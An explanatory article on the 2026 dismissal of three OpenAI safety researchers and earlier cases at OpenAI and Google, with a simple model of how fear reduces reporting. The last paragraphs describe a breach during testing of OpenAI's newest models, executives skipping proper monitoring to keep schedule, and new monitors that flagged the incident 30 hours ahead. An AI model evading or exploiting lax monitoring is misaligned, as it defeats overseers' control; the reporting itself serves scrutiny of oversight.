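The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company gave its reason about METR orally, not in writing, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody had done so. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

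Balesni did share some materials with people outside OpenAI. Given his defence, the remaining questions are whether he had permission and whether he removed enough from the materials. Neither side has published them.

Later that month, it emerged that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal were set to delete messages automatically (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs.

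Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them routinely. But they make it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence. A company can reasonably require staff to keep records when they discuss its unreleased models with outsiders.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal notes that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about a secret technique behind the company's Astra model, and the three researchers deny being its source. These events don't show that the researchers broke a rule, but they make an overreaction by a worried security department about as plausible as a plan to silence critics.

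However, OpenAI had itself sought to reassure Congress by pointing lawmakers to independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research, according to a follow-up letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar. Staff might reasonably have thought that frank discussion with both organisations was welcome. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports that the three had been fighting to let outsiders examine the company's systems.

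Because OpenAI has not published its evidence, other employees cannot tell which conduct would get them fired. The company may have good reasons for withholding it, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November.

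SB 53 may not help the researchers even if their account is accurate, because it does not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt. They would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warning a superior about a catastrophic danger, since the company would then have to prove that it had another sufficient reason for firing them.

### How dismissals affect the people who stay

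The researchers wrote that the abruptness of their dismissals was "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Nobody has measured such an effect at OpenAI, but a simple model shows when it would matter most. If *n* employees notice a danger and each independently reports it with probability *p*, the chance that the company hears about it is

$$P(\text{at least one report}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

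If fear of dismissal reduces *p*, each person's chance of reporting a danger they know about, from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 12 people reports it falls from 93 per cent to 46 per cent. If only three people know, it falls from 49 per cent to 14 per cent. Fear is therefore proportionally more damaging when there are few potential witnesses, and companies often restrict knowledge of their most advanced models to small teams.

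Employees also watch what their colleagues do. One person's report may encourage others to report, or each may assume that someone else already has.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI and Google

In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said, in an account Zvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, that he had sent the board a memo about weak security and then lost his job over a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive from it. OpenAI said his security concerns were not the reason. The two sides disagreed on almost exactly the same points in 2026.

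Timnit Gebru's employment at Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team, ended in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She had written it with colleagues and outside academics on the dangers of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from web text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says she was fired.

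Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that the team had submitted it for review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. A colleague replied that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive information, never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest.

In February 2021 Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Dean apologised the same month for how the company had handled Gebru's departure and announced changes to its research review.

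In each of these disputes, the employer cited a rule about procedure or confidentiality, while the employee said they were punished for their criticism. Both can be true, because many people break minor rules about documents and email access, and a manager who wants to remove a critic can often find a violation. Outsiders could test for this by checking whether the company also punishes colleagues who break the same rule without criticising anyone, but none of the companies has published that information.

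The Google case is easier to judge in one respect than a case involving deleted messages. A conference published Gebru's paper in March 2021, so anyone could read it and decide whether Google's objections justified suppressing it.

### Other cases in 2026 and the role of unions

In early 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Landymore reported that she called the allegation "absolutely false". The evidence is again private. Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team around the same time, although the team's leader said its research was coming to an end.

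A former Anthropic employee also testified publicly that year about the dangers of AI, and CBS News called the witness a whistleblower. Such testimony can inform lawmakers even when the witness does not accuse a company of breaking any rule.

Some employees have acted collectively, since a company can't easily fire several hundred people at once. Workers at Google's parent company announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, a month after Gebru's departure. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

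A union could negotiate fair dismissal procedures, which would help employees in disputes like those at OpenAI whether or not the danger involved illegal conduct. American labour law protects workers who act together over pay and working conditions, but it offers weaker protection when they object only to what their employer sells.

### Whether reports have changed products or prevented harm

A few employees' reports have clearly changed products. In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. When Jones published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission,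 and CNBC reported his findings. Within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had listed, though other requests still produced violent images.

The order of events is good evidence that Jones's campaign caused the change, since three months of internal reports had not produced it. It doesn't show whether the board, the regulator or the publicity prompted the change, or how many people the new filters protected.

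Quiet successes, like the engineer's report about the crane safety simulations, are probably much more common than public ones, because nobody has a reason to contact a journalist once a manager has fixed the bug.

Reports can also be mistaken. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told colleagues and then the press that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Few AI researchers believed him. Google said it had investigated the claim and found it "wholly unfounded", then fired him for violating its data security policies. A good reporting channel needs people who can assess a report on its merits. It should also protect employees who are honestly wrong, because they can rarely be certain before an investigation.

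The Hugging Face breach offers the best chance to estimate how much harm resulted from ignoring a report. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the models' release on schedule, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*. Constantin reports that OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply when Casar first asked about the incident.

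By late October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had also built new monitors and run them on records of the breach, where they flagged the problem more than 30 hours in advance. This result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because their designers already knew what had gone wrong. Monitors built months earlier might have missed the warning signs or produced so many false alarms that staff ignored them. But even half as much warning would have given OpenAI about 15 hours to stop the test.
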